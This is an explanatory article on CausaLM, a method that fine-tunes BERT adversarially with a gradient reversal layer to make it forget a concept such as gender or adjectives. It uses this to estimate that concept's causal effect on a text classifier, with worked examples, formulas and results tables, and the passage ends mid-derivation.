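# Adversarial fine-tuning to make text encoders forget a concept for causal effect estimation

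## How much a concept in a text changes a classifier's output

Adversarial fine-tuning for causal effect estimation measures how strongly a text classifier depends on a particular property of its input. A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to texts, such as "positive" or "negative" to film reviews. The property, or concept, might be the topic of a text, its use of adjectives, or the gender of the person it describes. Researchers train a copy of part of the classifier until that copy no longer carries the concept, then compare the predictions from the two versions. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2020) introduced the method. In one of the paper's motivating examples, a model that predicts a patient's condition from clinical notes might depend on one doctor's wordy style, and would then fail on another doctor's patients.

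The example throughout is a sentence from the paper's test data, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". An emotion classifier returns a probability for each emotion label. Suppose it gives "joy" a probability of 0.92. We can measure directly how much Sara's gender affects that probability by running the classifier again on "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym". If the probability of joy drops to 0.85, gender made a difference of 0.07 in this sentence. The sentence about Dan is a counterfactual text, meaning the text as it would have been if one concept had differed and everything else had stayed the same. Even in this short sentence, changing the gender means changing both the name and the pronoun, because a concept can be spread over a whole text.

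### Encoders, classifier heads and probes

The classifiers in this line of work have two parts. An encoder turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that researchers call its representation, and a small classifier head turns the vector into probabilities. The encoder in CausaLM is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, released at Google. BERT splits a text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special marker in front. In its smaller version, 12 layers then process the sequence, and each layer recomputes a vector of 768 numbers for every piece in the light of the pieces on both sides. The final vector at the front marker, $h$, stands for the whole text. The head holds one vector of weights $w_k$ for each label $k$ and computes

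$$p_k = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h)}$$

This step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

To pre-train BERT, Devlin and colleagues hid 15 per cent of the word pieces in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and trained the model to fill them in. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence follows another. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and continues on a smaller data set, usually one with labels for the task. It changes all 110 million parameters, the encoder's as well as the head's. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their fine-tuning results in an hour or less on one Cloud TPU, which is AI hardware that Google rents out. It is therefore realistic to train an extra copy of the encoder just to measure one concept.

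Because no entry in the vector is labeled "gender", researchers test for the concept with a probe, a new classifier that they train to predict it from the encoder's vectors while the encoder stays fixed. If a probe can predict from the vector that Sara is a woman, the representation encodes gender, but the emotion head may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that the probe and the original model are trained separately, and that the probe's accuracy has no connection to the original task. It cites experiments in which every training example for the original task had the same value of a property, so the property was useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it.

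Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's representations to see how its predictions changed. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. Other work that Belinkov reviews did find a link between how easily a property can be extracted and how much a model relies on it, so probing results can be a hint about a property's effect, but they do not measure it.

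### Why comparing group averages misleads

An analyst with a test set but no counterfactual texts might try a shortcut: average the classifier's outputs over the sentences about women, do the same for men, and subtract. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, named this comparison CONEXP, for conditional expectation. With $f(X)$ for the classifier's output on a text $X$, and $C=1$ for texts that have the concept,

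$$\text{CONEXP} = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C=0]$$

On a finite test set each expectation is a plain average over the group.

When concepts occur together, the effect of any one of them is hard to measure. For example, a test set might have 200 sentences in which most of the joyful ones are about women. The figures below are invented and show the average probability that two classifiers assign to "joy".

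| | Number about women | Number about men | Classifier A, women | Classifier A, men | Classifier B, women | Classifier B, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful sentences | 80 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Other sentences | 20 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total, or group average | 100 | 100 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Gender has no effect on Classifier A's output, yet its CONEXP is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Classifier B lowers the probability of joy by 0.30 whenever the person is a woman, but its CONEXP is zero. An auditor who relied on group averages would therefore wrongly conclude that A is biased and B is not.

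Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor is related to both the concept and the output, so comparing the groups also picks up that factor's influence. In the table, that factor is the emotion in the sentence. Feder and colleagues give the example of political commentary, where the politician being discussed affects both the author's adjectives and much else in the text. Comparing articles with and without positive adjectives then partly compares articles about different politicians.

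Goyal and colleagues measured the size of the error on images, where they could make exact counterfactuals. In their simplest data set, each picture shows one bar, the classifier labels it horizontal or vertical, and the concept is the bar's colour. When 60 per cent of the horizontal bars and 40 per cent of the vertical ones were red, recolouring a bar had an effect of 0.00 on the classifier, but CONEXP gave 0.21. Nearly all of that figure reflects the make-up of the data, since CONEXP would give 0.20 for a perfect classifier that ignored colour if the two classes were equally large. When 99 per cent of the horizontal bars and 1 per cent of the vertical ones were red, the classifier did depend on colour, but CONEXP gave 1.00 when the true effect was 0.58.

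On text, by contrast, CONEXP mostly underestimated the effect. In seven of nine experiments by Feder and colleagues, its estimate was well below the effect they measured with counterfactual texts. In one of the seven, deleting the adjectives from reviews changed a sentiment classifier's output by 0.397 on average, but CONEXP gave 0.01. Confounding can hardly explain all of that gap, because adjectives and sentiment were almost uncorrelated in that version of the data. Another cause is that the measured effect averages the size of the change in each review, whereas CONEXP subtracts one group's average output from another's, so increases and decreases cancel out.

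Comparing women and men within each row of the table removes the confounding. Statisticians call this adjustment, and it works here because the table lists the only confounder. In real texts, the analyst would need a label for every concept associated with gender. Goyal and colleagues saw little hope of accounting for all the confounders in natural images, and there is no reason to be more optimistic about language. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on methods that use only observed data. For any such method and any process that generates the texts, adding one hidden confounder to the process is enough to construct a case in which the method ranks two concepts in the wrong order of importance. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are.

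### Interventions and the causal concept effect

Causal inference has a notation for the difference between finding sentences about women and making sentences be about women. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C=1]$ for the average of an outcome $Y$ among the cases where $C$ happens to equal 1. With his do-operator, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(C=1)]$ is the average that would result if someone set $C$ to 1 in every case and left everything upstream of it alone. The average treatment effect of a treatment $T$ is then

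$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=0)]$$

A randomised drug trial estimates a causal effect by comparing patients who were given the drug with those who weren't. This simple comparison is sound because the drug is assigned at random, so no other characteristic of the patients is systematically related to the treatment.

Goyal and colleagues carried the idea over to classifiers, with a concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome. They worked with images, but the same definitions fit text:

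$$(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad X = g(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_X)$$

Here $h$ draws the values of the concepts, which may be correlated, and $g$ produces the text from them. The two $\epsilon$ terms stand for chance and for everything without a name. For the sentence about Sara, $C_0$ could be gender and $C_1$ the emotion. Applying $do(C_0=a)$ overwrites the value that $h$ drew for gender and keeps the other concepts, the function $g$ and the noise as they were. The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is

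$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(X) \mid do(C_0=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(X) \mid do(C_0=0)]$$

Taking women as $C_0=1$, it equals 0 for classifier A in the table and −0.30 for classifier B, which are the right answers.

With several labels, $f(X)$ is a vector of probabilities, so the difference between two outputs is also a vector. Feder and colleagues reduce it to one number by summing the absolute values of its entries. If the output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the original text and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) on the counterfactual, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The sum can be as large as 2, and it measures how much the output changed but not in which direction, because taking absolute values removes the signs.

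The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. Topics violate this assumption when a model describes each text as a mixture of topics whose shares add up to one, because a smaller share for politics then means a larger share for other topics. The assumption can also fail when one concept causes another. If a doctor's treatment advice follows entirely from a diagnosis of depression, changing the diagnosis in a note but keeping the advice makes the note incoherent.

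Where the assumption holds, the step from text to output is fully known, since anyone with access to the classifier can run it on any text. The unknown step is $g$, which in practice is usually a person writing. Given the sentences about Sara and Dan, the effect of gender is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two, but getting the second sentence is hard.

### Effects on a model and effects in the world

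The causal concept effect describes a classifier. It doesn't show whether women in fact feel more joy on the way to the gym. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) compares effects on a model's outputs with effects on human ratings. Paid workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the food or the service, and other people rated the results. The dataset has 15,089 texts in total. In the paper's toy example, a review with excellent lobster, excellent decor and a rude waiter gets four stars. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two, so the effect of food on human ratings is a fall of two stars. The effect on a model is calculated from the same pair of texts, using the model's outputs instead of the human ratings, and it may be larger, smaller or absent.

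A concept's effect on a classifier's output can differ greatly from its effect on the outcome being predicted. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wrote causal rules for a simulated population of nurses, had a language model turn the resulting profiles into interviews, and used several models to predict each nurse's risk of workplace violence. Under the rules, changing a nurse's gender moved the outcome by 1.271 on their scale. It moved the output of Qwen-2.5, a small model fine-tuned on such interviews, by 1.314, and the output of Llama-3.1, which had no training on the interviews, by 0.227. Toker and colleagues attribute such low sensitivity to demographic concepts to the companies' efforts to reduce bias after pre-training. Part of the difference may also be because Llama-3.1 had no chance to learn the invented rules.

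### Changing the representation instead of the text

In 2020 Feder and colleagues considered two sources of counterfactual texts, human writers and generative models, and found neither workable in general. Human writing is too expensive and slow for large data sets, and even a careful writer cannot make some edits, such as putting a clinical note into another doctor's style. Goyal and colleagues had used a generative model to produce counterfactual images with fair success, but the text generators of the time could not reliably change one concept and preserve the rest. A program can delete adjectives, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table". Replacing the politician in an opinion piece is much harder, because the related topics, events and other people have to change too, and changing the topic of a review means writing a new review.

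Two years later, Abraham and colleagues still described automatic generation as challenging. Language models can now write such texts. Gat and colleagues prompted a model to change a single concept while holding the confounders fixed. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), the model also checks whether its edit took effect.

CausaLM leaves the text alone and intervenes on the encoder. Write $\phi$ for the original encoder and $\phi^{C}$ for a counterfactual encoder that has lost the concept $C$. The requirement is

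$$f(\phi^{C}(X)) = f(\phi^{C}(X'))$$

for any two texts $X$ and $X'$ that differ in $C$ and in nothing else. The sentences about Sara and Dan should lead to the same prediction. An encoder that mapped every text to one and the same vector would also satisfy the equation, so Feder and colleagues add a condition: the new encoder must represent the remaining concepts much as the original does, and "excited" has to come through intact. They pursue both aims by fine-tuning the encoder against a classifier that predicts the unwanted concept, and they estimate the effect from the gap between the predictions with $\phi$ and with $\phi^{C}$.

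## Training an encoder to forget one concept and keep another

Before training BERT on a labelled task, developers sometimes continue its pre-training on texts that resemble those of the task. CausaLM uses this extra stage to make the encoder forget a concept. Feder and colleagues keep BERT's two original exercises, filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another, and attach new heads to the encoder. One head predicts the treated concept, whose effect they want to estimate. This head is the adversary, because training changes the encoder to make the head's predictions worse. Another head predicts a control concept, a possible confounder that the encoder should keep, and training changes the encoder to improve this head's predictions.

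This training produces the counterfactual encoder, BERT-CF. Feder and colleagues compare it with BERT-O, the original encoder as Google released it, and with BERT-MLM, a copy fine-tuned on the same texts without concept heads. BERT-MLM shows how much of a change comes just from the extra training on those texts.

The adversarial fine-tuning happens before the emotion or sentiment classifier is trained. Feder and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that adversarial training can interfere with a model's main task, and they argue that a separate stage avoids a direct conflict. But a separate stage doesn't protect information that the task will need later. If removing gender also damages the encoder's information about joy, the emotion classifier can use only what remains.

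### The loss and its two directions

Each head's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Over $n$ training examples the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathcal{L}^{i}_{mlm} + \mathcal{L}^{i}_{nsp} + \mathcal{L}^{i}_{cc} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{i}_{tc}\right)$$

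*mlm* stands for predicting the hidden words, *nsp* for next-sentence prediction, *cc* for the control concept and *tc* for the treated concept. If there are several control concepts, each has its own term. $\lambda$ sets the weight of forgetting relative to the other terms, and Feder and colleagues set it to 1. The table shows how training changes each loss through each group of weights.

| Weights | Hidden-word loss | Next-sentence loss | Control loss | Treated-concept loss |
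|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | minimise | minimise | minimise | maximise |
| Hidden-word head | minimise | | | |
| Next-sentence head | | minimise | | |
| Control head | | | minimise | |
| Adversary | | | | minimise |

The minus sign in the formula can mislead. If every weight in the network simply minimised $\mathcal{L}$, the adversary would maximise its own loss, and it could do that by confidently calling every woman a man. The encoder could then keep all its information about gender while the combined loss went on falling. Training looks for a saddle point instead, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, defined for a similar problem. In CausaLM's terms, with $\theta$ for the weights of each part,

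$$(\hat\theta_{bert},\hat\theta_{mlm},\hat\theta_{nsp},\hat\theta_{cc}) = \arg\min \mathcal{L}(\,\cdot\,,\hat\theta_{tc}), \qquad \hat\theta_{tc} = \arg\max_{\theta_{tc}} \mathcal{L}$$

The treated-concept loss has a minus sign in $\mathcal{L}$, so maximising $\mathcal{L}$ over the adversary's weights minimises the adversary's loss. At a saddle point, neither side can improve its objective by changing only its own weights.

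Ganin and Lempitsky wanted image classifiers trained on one kind of picture to work on another. Their adversary predicted which of two collections an image came from, and their encoder learned to produce vectors that didn't reveal this. A classifier trained on plain handwritten digits reached 57 per cent accuracy on digits with photographic backgrounds, and adversarial training raised this to 81 per cent. Training on labelled digits with photographic backgrounds gave 99 per cent. The method failed to adapt a classifier from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers. CausaLM uses the same technique, but its adversary predicts a concept instead of a collection.

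### One batch, forward and backward

Standard training software adjusts every weight to reduce a single loss, so it has no direct way to make the encoder increase the adversary's loss while the adversary reduces it. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the encoder's vector forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient (how the loss would respond to a small change in each number) by $-\lambda$.

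For the gender experiments, Feder and colleagues used batches of 24 sentences. Suppose that one of these is "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". The training program hides some of the word pieces, the encoder turns the sentence into vectors, and each head makes its prediction. Write $h$ for the vector that reaches the gender head. In a simplified version of that head, with a single vector of weights $w$, the probability of "woman" might be

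$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-w\cdot h)} = 0.9$$

The head's loss on this sentence is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{tc}}{\partial w} = -(1-p)\,h = -0.1\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{tc}}{\partial h} = -(1-p)\,w = -0.1\,w$$

A training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, so the head's weights move slightly in the direction of $h$. This increases $w\cdot h$ and the probability the head assigns to "woman" for Sara. The second gradient passes back through the reversal layer, which turns $-0.1\,w$ into $+0.1\,\lambda w$. Backpropagation carries this signal through all 12 layers of the encoder, and the resulting weight changes push $h$ in the direction of $-w$, which reduces $w\cdot h$ and the probability of "woman". Without the reversal layer, the same step would have made Sara's gender easier to predict from $h$.

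Gradients from the other three heads reach the encoder with their ordinary signs. With $\mu$ for the size of the step, the encoder's whole update is

$$\theta_{bert} \leftarrow \theta_{bert} - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{mlm}}{\partial \theta_{bert}} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{nsp}}{\partial \theta_{bert}} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{cc}}{\partial \theta_{bert}} - \lambda\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{tc}}{\partial \theta_{bert}}\right)$$

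A longer version of the work, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), has the layer multiply by $-1$ and puts $\lambda$ into the loss, so $\lambda$ also scales the adversary's own steps. The two versions are identical when $\lambda = 1$.

Gradient reversal updates the encoder and the adversary in the same backward pass. An alternative is to train them in turns, freezing one while updating the other. In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) note that alternating gives more control over the balance between the two, but they chose gradient reversal because other researchers had found it easier to optimise.

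The factor $1-p$ makes the encoder's gradient smallest when the concept is easiest to detect. If the adversary assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct label, the factor is only 0.01. Ganin and Lempitsky tried training the encoder towards the wrong label instead, which makes the gradient nine times as large at $p=0.9$, but they saw no significant improvement.

The push on the encoder continues even after the adversary's predictions fall to chance. If the adversary were fixed, the encoder would keep changing until the adversary classified Sara as a man with near certainty, and gender would be as readable as before, with the labels swapped. Forgetting therefore depends on continuing to train the adversary so that it corrects its wrong predictions. Ganin and Lempitsky also raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1, because the adversary's signal is noisy early in training. Feder and colleagues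 list a single value of $\lambda$ and chose not to tune it or their other settings.

### What the adversary's loss measures

Ganin and Lempitsky stated a condition for the whole approach. The adversary's loss indicates how similar two groups of vectors are, provided that the adversary has learned to separate them as well as possible. Xie and colleagues worked out what follows for an adversary that meets this condition. Hold the encoder fixed, let $p(c \mid h)$ be the true probability of the concept value $c$ among texts with the vector $h$, and let $q(c \mid h)$ be the adversary's output. The adversary's average loss then splits into two parts:

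$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(C \mid h)] = H(C \mid h) + \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\big)\big]$$

The first part, the conditional entropy $H(C \mid h)$, is the uncertainty about the concept that remains once the vector is known. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two match. The best possible adversary therefore outputs the true probabilities, and its loss equals $H(C \mid h)$. An encoder that maximises this adversary's loss maximises the remaining uncertainty about the concept.

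If half of the sentences are about women, the uncertainty about gender is at most $\log 2$, or 0.693, which it reaches when the vectors give no information about gender. If the vectors always allowed a correct judgement of "90 per cent woman" or "90 per cent man", the uncertainty would be 0.325.

The same reasoning applies to the other heads. With $W$ for the hidden words, $N$ for the next-sentence answer and $K$ for the control concept, an encoder $\phi$ whose heads are all optimal solves

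$$\min_{\phi}\; H(W \mid h) + H(N \mid h) + H(K \mid h) - \lambda H(C \mid h)$$

Without the first three terms, the encoder could solve the task perfectly by giving every text the same vector. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes the ideal for keeping information as being able to reconstruct the original vector exactly from the new vector and the value of the concept. CausaLM's loss sets a much lower standard, since it rewards the encoder only for keeping information that helps with the hidden words, the next-sentence exercise and the control concept.

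Whether an encoder can forget one concept and keep another depends on how the two are related. Xie and colleagues give the example of a photograph whose lighting has nothing to do with the identity of the person in it. An encoder can then drop the lighting and keep the identity, and with enough capacity the best solution is the same for any $\lambda$. When the concept to be forgotten helps with the other predictions, $\lambda$ determines the trade-off between forgetting it and making those predictions well. This is at least partly the case in CausaLM's gender experiment, because filling in "she" after "Sara feels excited as" requires information about Sara's gender.

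Xie and colleagues tested their version on data about people's credit, savings and health. A logistic regression fitted to the trained encoder's vectors predicted gender or age about as well as always guessing the more common value. The theory, however, assumes models of unlimited capacity and enough training time. A real adversary usually falls short of the optimum, so the encoder can raise the adversary's loss by increasing the second part of the sum, without increasing uncertainty about the concept. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) names this shortfall as a possible source of error and suggests training the adversary for longer. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) treats the adversary used in training as a stand-in for an unknown one trained after the encoder is fixed, which may well be better. In 2026 Saillenfest still described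 removing a concept so that non-linear classifiers cannot recover it as an open challenge, and counted CausaLM among the attempts.

### Heads for adjectives, topics, gender and race

Feder and colleagues built heads for four concepts. They used product and film reviews for adjectives and topics, and 33,738 template-based sentences about named people for gender and race.

| Treated concept | Task of the final classifier | The adversary predicts | The control head predicts |
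|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Sentiment of a review | Whether a selected word is an adjective | The part of speech of each other word |
| Topic | Sentiment of a review | Whether the topic's share is above its median | The same for a second topic |
| Gender | Emotion in a sentence | The person's gender | The person's race |
| Race | Emotion in a sentence | The person's race | The person's gender |

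The adjective head, which is the adversary, predicts whether individual words are adjectives. An automatic tagger marks the part of speech of every word. The program then selects all the adjectives in a review and an equal number of other words, so that random guessing is right half the time. As in BERT's pre-training, it replaces 80 per cent of the selected words with a mask marker, leaves 10 per cent unchanged and swaps 10 per cent for random words. If it masks "lovely" in "It's a lovely table", the adjective head has to predict from the context whether the missing word is an adjective. The control head predicts the parts of speech of the remaining words. Adjectives don't count towards its loss, because giving them a special "no label" tag would have taught the encoder to recognise them.

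This adversary fits its purpose only loosely. It works mostly at positions where a mask marker has replaced the word, so it penalises the encoder for retaining clues that a position holds an adjective. It does little to train the encoder directly to ignore the meaning of a visible adjective such as "lovely", which a sentiment classifier would most plausibly use.

Feder and colleagues used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to identify 50 topics. The reviews came from five categories: books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and films. For each category, the treated topic is the one whose average share of a review is furthest above its average in the other categories, and the control topic is the one with the next largest gap. The film topic makes up 28 per cent of the average film review but only 0.2 per cent of the average kitchen review.

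Topic labels of this kind require no human work, so the approach extends easily to new collections of text. However, a topic model does not separate subject from opinion. The film topic's top ten words include "acting", "plot" and "bad", so an encoder that forgets this topic may also lose some of the review's sentiment.

Gender and race are simpler because every sentence about a named person has a label for both concepts. Each name comes from a list of male or female names, and the data set also tags it as African American or European. Switching the treated concept from gender to race only requires moving the gradient reversal layer from one head to the other.

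### How the causal graph decides what to keep

The research question determines which concept the encoder should forget. The choice of control concepts depends on assumptions about how the texts came about, which Feder and colleagues draw as a causal graph. Arrows run from each concept to the text, from the text to its representation, and from the representation to the classifier's output. A dashed line between two concepts means that one may influence the other or that they may share an unobserved cause.

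The adversary predicts the treated concept, and control heads can predict concepts that share a dashed line with it. In the political commentary example, the adversary predicts adjectives, and a control head could predict the political orientation of the politician discussed. Training then has to remove traces of the adjectives while preserving the article's information about the politician.

The texts alone can't establish that a causal graph is correct. If the analyst leaves out a confounder, no head trains the encoder to keep it, and the encoder may lose it together with the treated concept. The comparison between the two encoders would then include the confounder's influence. Feder and colleagues respond that explanation methods without a graph also make assumptions but leave them unstated. An explicit graph lets readers criticize the assumptions, but a confounder that nobody thought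 of will still be missing from it.

For some causal graphs, no choice of heads works. In the clinical example, suppose that depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts all influence the doctor's recommendation, which in turn shapes the note. An analyst who wants the effect of depression can't hold the recommendation fixed, because it partly follows from the depression. The method still produces a number, but it combines the direct effect of depression with the effect that runs through the recommendation. Choosing the recommendation as the treated concept is worse, because the whole text in this graph comes from the recommendation, and a note without one would have to be blank.

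Feder and colleagues conclude that the method can estimate neither effect if depression alone determines the recommendation. Once the encoder has forgotten the depression, nothing indicates what the doctor would have recommended. If the control head can predict the recommendation from a vector, an adversary can infer the depression from the same vector. The encoder therefore cannot both forget the depression and keep the recommendation, and $\lambda$ only influences which of these aims fails.

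Even a concept with no such chain of causes can be hard to isolate. Word length, which Feder and colleagues suggest as a rough indicator of a doctor's wordy style, also depends on the section of the note, because the vital-signs section has short words whoever writes it. Feder and colleagues know of no test for predicting which other concepts an intervention on style would change.

### Evidence of forgetting and retention

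Feder and colleagues trained each encoder for five epochs, or passes through the training texts. The adversary's loss typically settled after one or two epochs and the control loss after about one. In the adjective experiment, adding the control head made the adversary's loss peak earlier and higher and settle later, but hardly affected the hidden-word loss.

Feder and colleagues conclude that the adversary did not damage the encoder as a language model. The hidden-word losses support this, since they were lower than BERT-MLM's for adjectives and topics and only slightly higher for gender. The loss for gender might have risen because pronouns became harder to fill in, but Feder and colleagues did not test that explanation.

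The adversary's loss is harder to interpret. A stable loss may mean that the encoder has forgotten the concept or that the adversary has stopped improving, and the level of the loss is meaningful only in comparison with that of a predictor that ignores the text. *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making* (Romanus, Jordan and Shetty, 2025), a later application to medical interviews, shows this problem. Romanus and colleagues trained BERT to forget chest pain, using 65,000 descriptions of patients, $\lambda = 6$ and no control head. The adversary's loss fell from 0.627 to 0.53, which they took as a sign that the model had not become better at detecting chest pain.

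A falling loss usually means better predictions. If about 22 per cent of the descriptions mentioned chest pain, a predictor that always gave this percentage would also have a loss of 0.53, so the result would be compatible with complete forgetting. If a third mentioned it, the same strategy would give a loss of 0.64, and the adversary's lower loss would mean it had found some information. Romanus and colleagues do not report the share, so we can't tell from their figures whether the forgetting was complete. They warn that imperfect forgetting could weaken the causal claims.

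A more direct check is to train a new probe on the finished encoder's vectors. Feder and colleagues found that such probes were very accurate on BERT-O and BERT-MLM, in some cases almost 100 per cent. On BERT-CF, accuracy dropped to slightly above chance for gender and adjectives, but forgetting was less complete for race and topics. These results are averages over three versions of each data set, with different correlations between concept and label, so they could hide a version where the encoder forgot less.

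Feder and colleagues warn against reading too much into probes. A probe's accuracy reflects how well that classifier can use the vectors and doesn't directly measure what information they contain, so a probe with a different design might detect information that theirs missed. They recommend probing to analysts who have no counterfactual texts and want to know whether the encoder has forgotten anything.

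Feder and colleagues used the same approach for the control concepts. Accuracy on BERT-CF was 2 to 10 percentage points lower than on BERT-O, which they describe as a very small difference. A loss of 10 points seems less minor given that the control concept is meant to prevent confounding. The test is also lenient, because the encoder had just been trained to make this prediction possible. The encoder may have lost more information about other concepts, and they accept that the reviews might well contain confounders they did not check. In the biased versions of the gender data, emotion is correlated with gender, and no control head helps the encoder retain information about emotion.

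The final check tests how the classifiers behave, without using a probe. If an encoder no longer carries information about gender, a classifier built on it can't use gender as a shortcut. In the most biased version of the gender data, 90 per cent of the joyful sentences were about women, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Feder and colleagues trained emotion classifiers on these sentences and tested them on data in which gender and emotion were almost unrelated, where a classifier that had learned to associate women with joy would make more mistakes. They ran corresponding tests for the other concepts, with the following accuracies.

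| Treated concept | BERT-O | BERT-MLM | BERT-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.793 |
| Topics | 0.584 | 0.564 | 0.742 |
| Gender | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.971 |
| Race | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.970 |

BERT-CF was the most accurate in all four cases. For gender and race, the error rate fell from almost 8 per cent to 3 per cent, so the encoder evidently kept most of what it needed to recognise emotions. The gain was largest for topics, where BERT-O was right only slightly more than half the time. BERT-MLM was slightly worse than BERT-O each time, so the extra training on the same texts does not explain the improvement. Feder and colleagues list only one random seed, so small differences in the table may be noise, but the gains from BERT-CF are much larger than the gap between BERT-O and BERT-MLM.

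The improvements do not follow the order of the probe results. The improvement was largest for topics, although the encoder had forgotten them less completely than gender, and it was as large for race as for gender. An encoder can apparently lose enough of a concept to weaken a classifier's shortcut while a fresh probe still detects traces of it. Partial forgetting may be enough if the only goal is a less biased classifier. Effect estimation requires more complete forgetting, because it treats BERT-CF's predictions as those of an encoder without the concept.

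## Turning two encoders into an effect estimate

To estimate the effect of gender, Feder and colleagues train an emotion classifier on each encoder, run both classifiers on the same test sentences and measure how far apart their predictions are. They call the average gap the textual representation-based average treatment effect, or TReATE. If BERT-CF has lost only information about gender, a large gap should mean that the original classifier relied on gender.

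### From paired predictions to one number

Feder and colleagues build the first classifier by adding a new layer to BERT-O and training it for 50 epochs on sentences with emotion labels. For the second classifier, they train another new layer on BERT-CF. The first layer would not work on BERT-CF because the adversarial fine-tuning changed all 12 layers of the encoder, and a direction in the vector that used to indicate joy may no longer do so. They describe this stage as training task-specific layers, which suggests that the encoders stay fixed. If the encoders were also trained, BERT-CF could relearn gender from any correlation between gender and emotion in the training data.

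Write $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the classifier on BERT-O assigns to label $k$ for the text $x$, and $p'_k(x)$ for the probability from the classifier on BERT-CF. The effect for a single text, which the paper calls TRITE (the I stands for "individual"), is

$$\text{TRITE}(x) = \sum_k |p_k(x) - p'_k(x)|$$

With three emotion labels and invented probabilities, the sentence about Sara going to the gym might give these results.

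| | Joy | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on BERT-O | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Classifier on BERT-CF | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Absolute difference | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The differences add up to 0.12. Half of this, 0.06, is the amount of probability that moved from joy to the other labels. The estimate of TReATE is the average of these sums over the set $I$ of test texts:

$$\widehat{\text{TReATE}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \text{TRITE}(x_i)$$

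Feder and colleagues describe TRITE in the text as the average of the absolute differences, but their formulas sum them. The gender data has five labels, so averaging would make every result on it one-fifth as large.

The test set for gender contains about 6,750 sentences, a fifth of the data. Calculating TReATE on them requires no counterfactual texts or gender labels, since the labels are used only to train the encoder. Abraham and colleagues list this as an advantage over methods that need to know, or predict, which concepts each test text contains. But every new treated concept requires another counterfactual encoder and classifier.

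### Averaging before or after taking absolute values

The paper's formal definition of TReATE describes a different calculation. With $z(X)$ and $z'(X)$ for the two classifiers' vectors of probabilities, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, the definition is

$$\text{TReATE} = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[z(X)] - \mathbb{E}[z'(X)]\,\big\|_1$$

This formula averages over the texts before taking absolute values, whereas the estimator takes absolute values for each text and then averages. If two texts have opposite changes, the changes cancel in the formula but not in the estimator.

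| | Classifier on BERT-O | Classifier on BERT-CF | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Second text | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Average of the two | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | |

The average outputs are identical, so the definition gives 0, but the estimator gives 0.4. On any set of texts, the estimator's result is at least as large as the definition's, and the two are equal only if each label's probability moves in the same direction in every text. A larger test set doesn't close the gap, because the estimator converges to a different quantity.

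With two separately trained classifiers, the definition would in fact be almost useless. Layers of this kind usually add a constant $b_k$ to the score for each label. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to that constant is zero, which means

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_k(x_i) - y_{ik}\big) = 0$$

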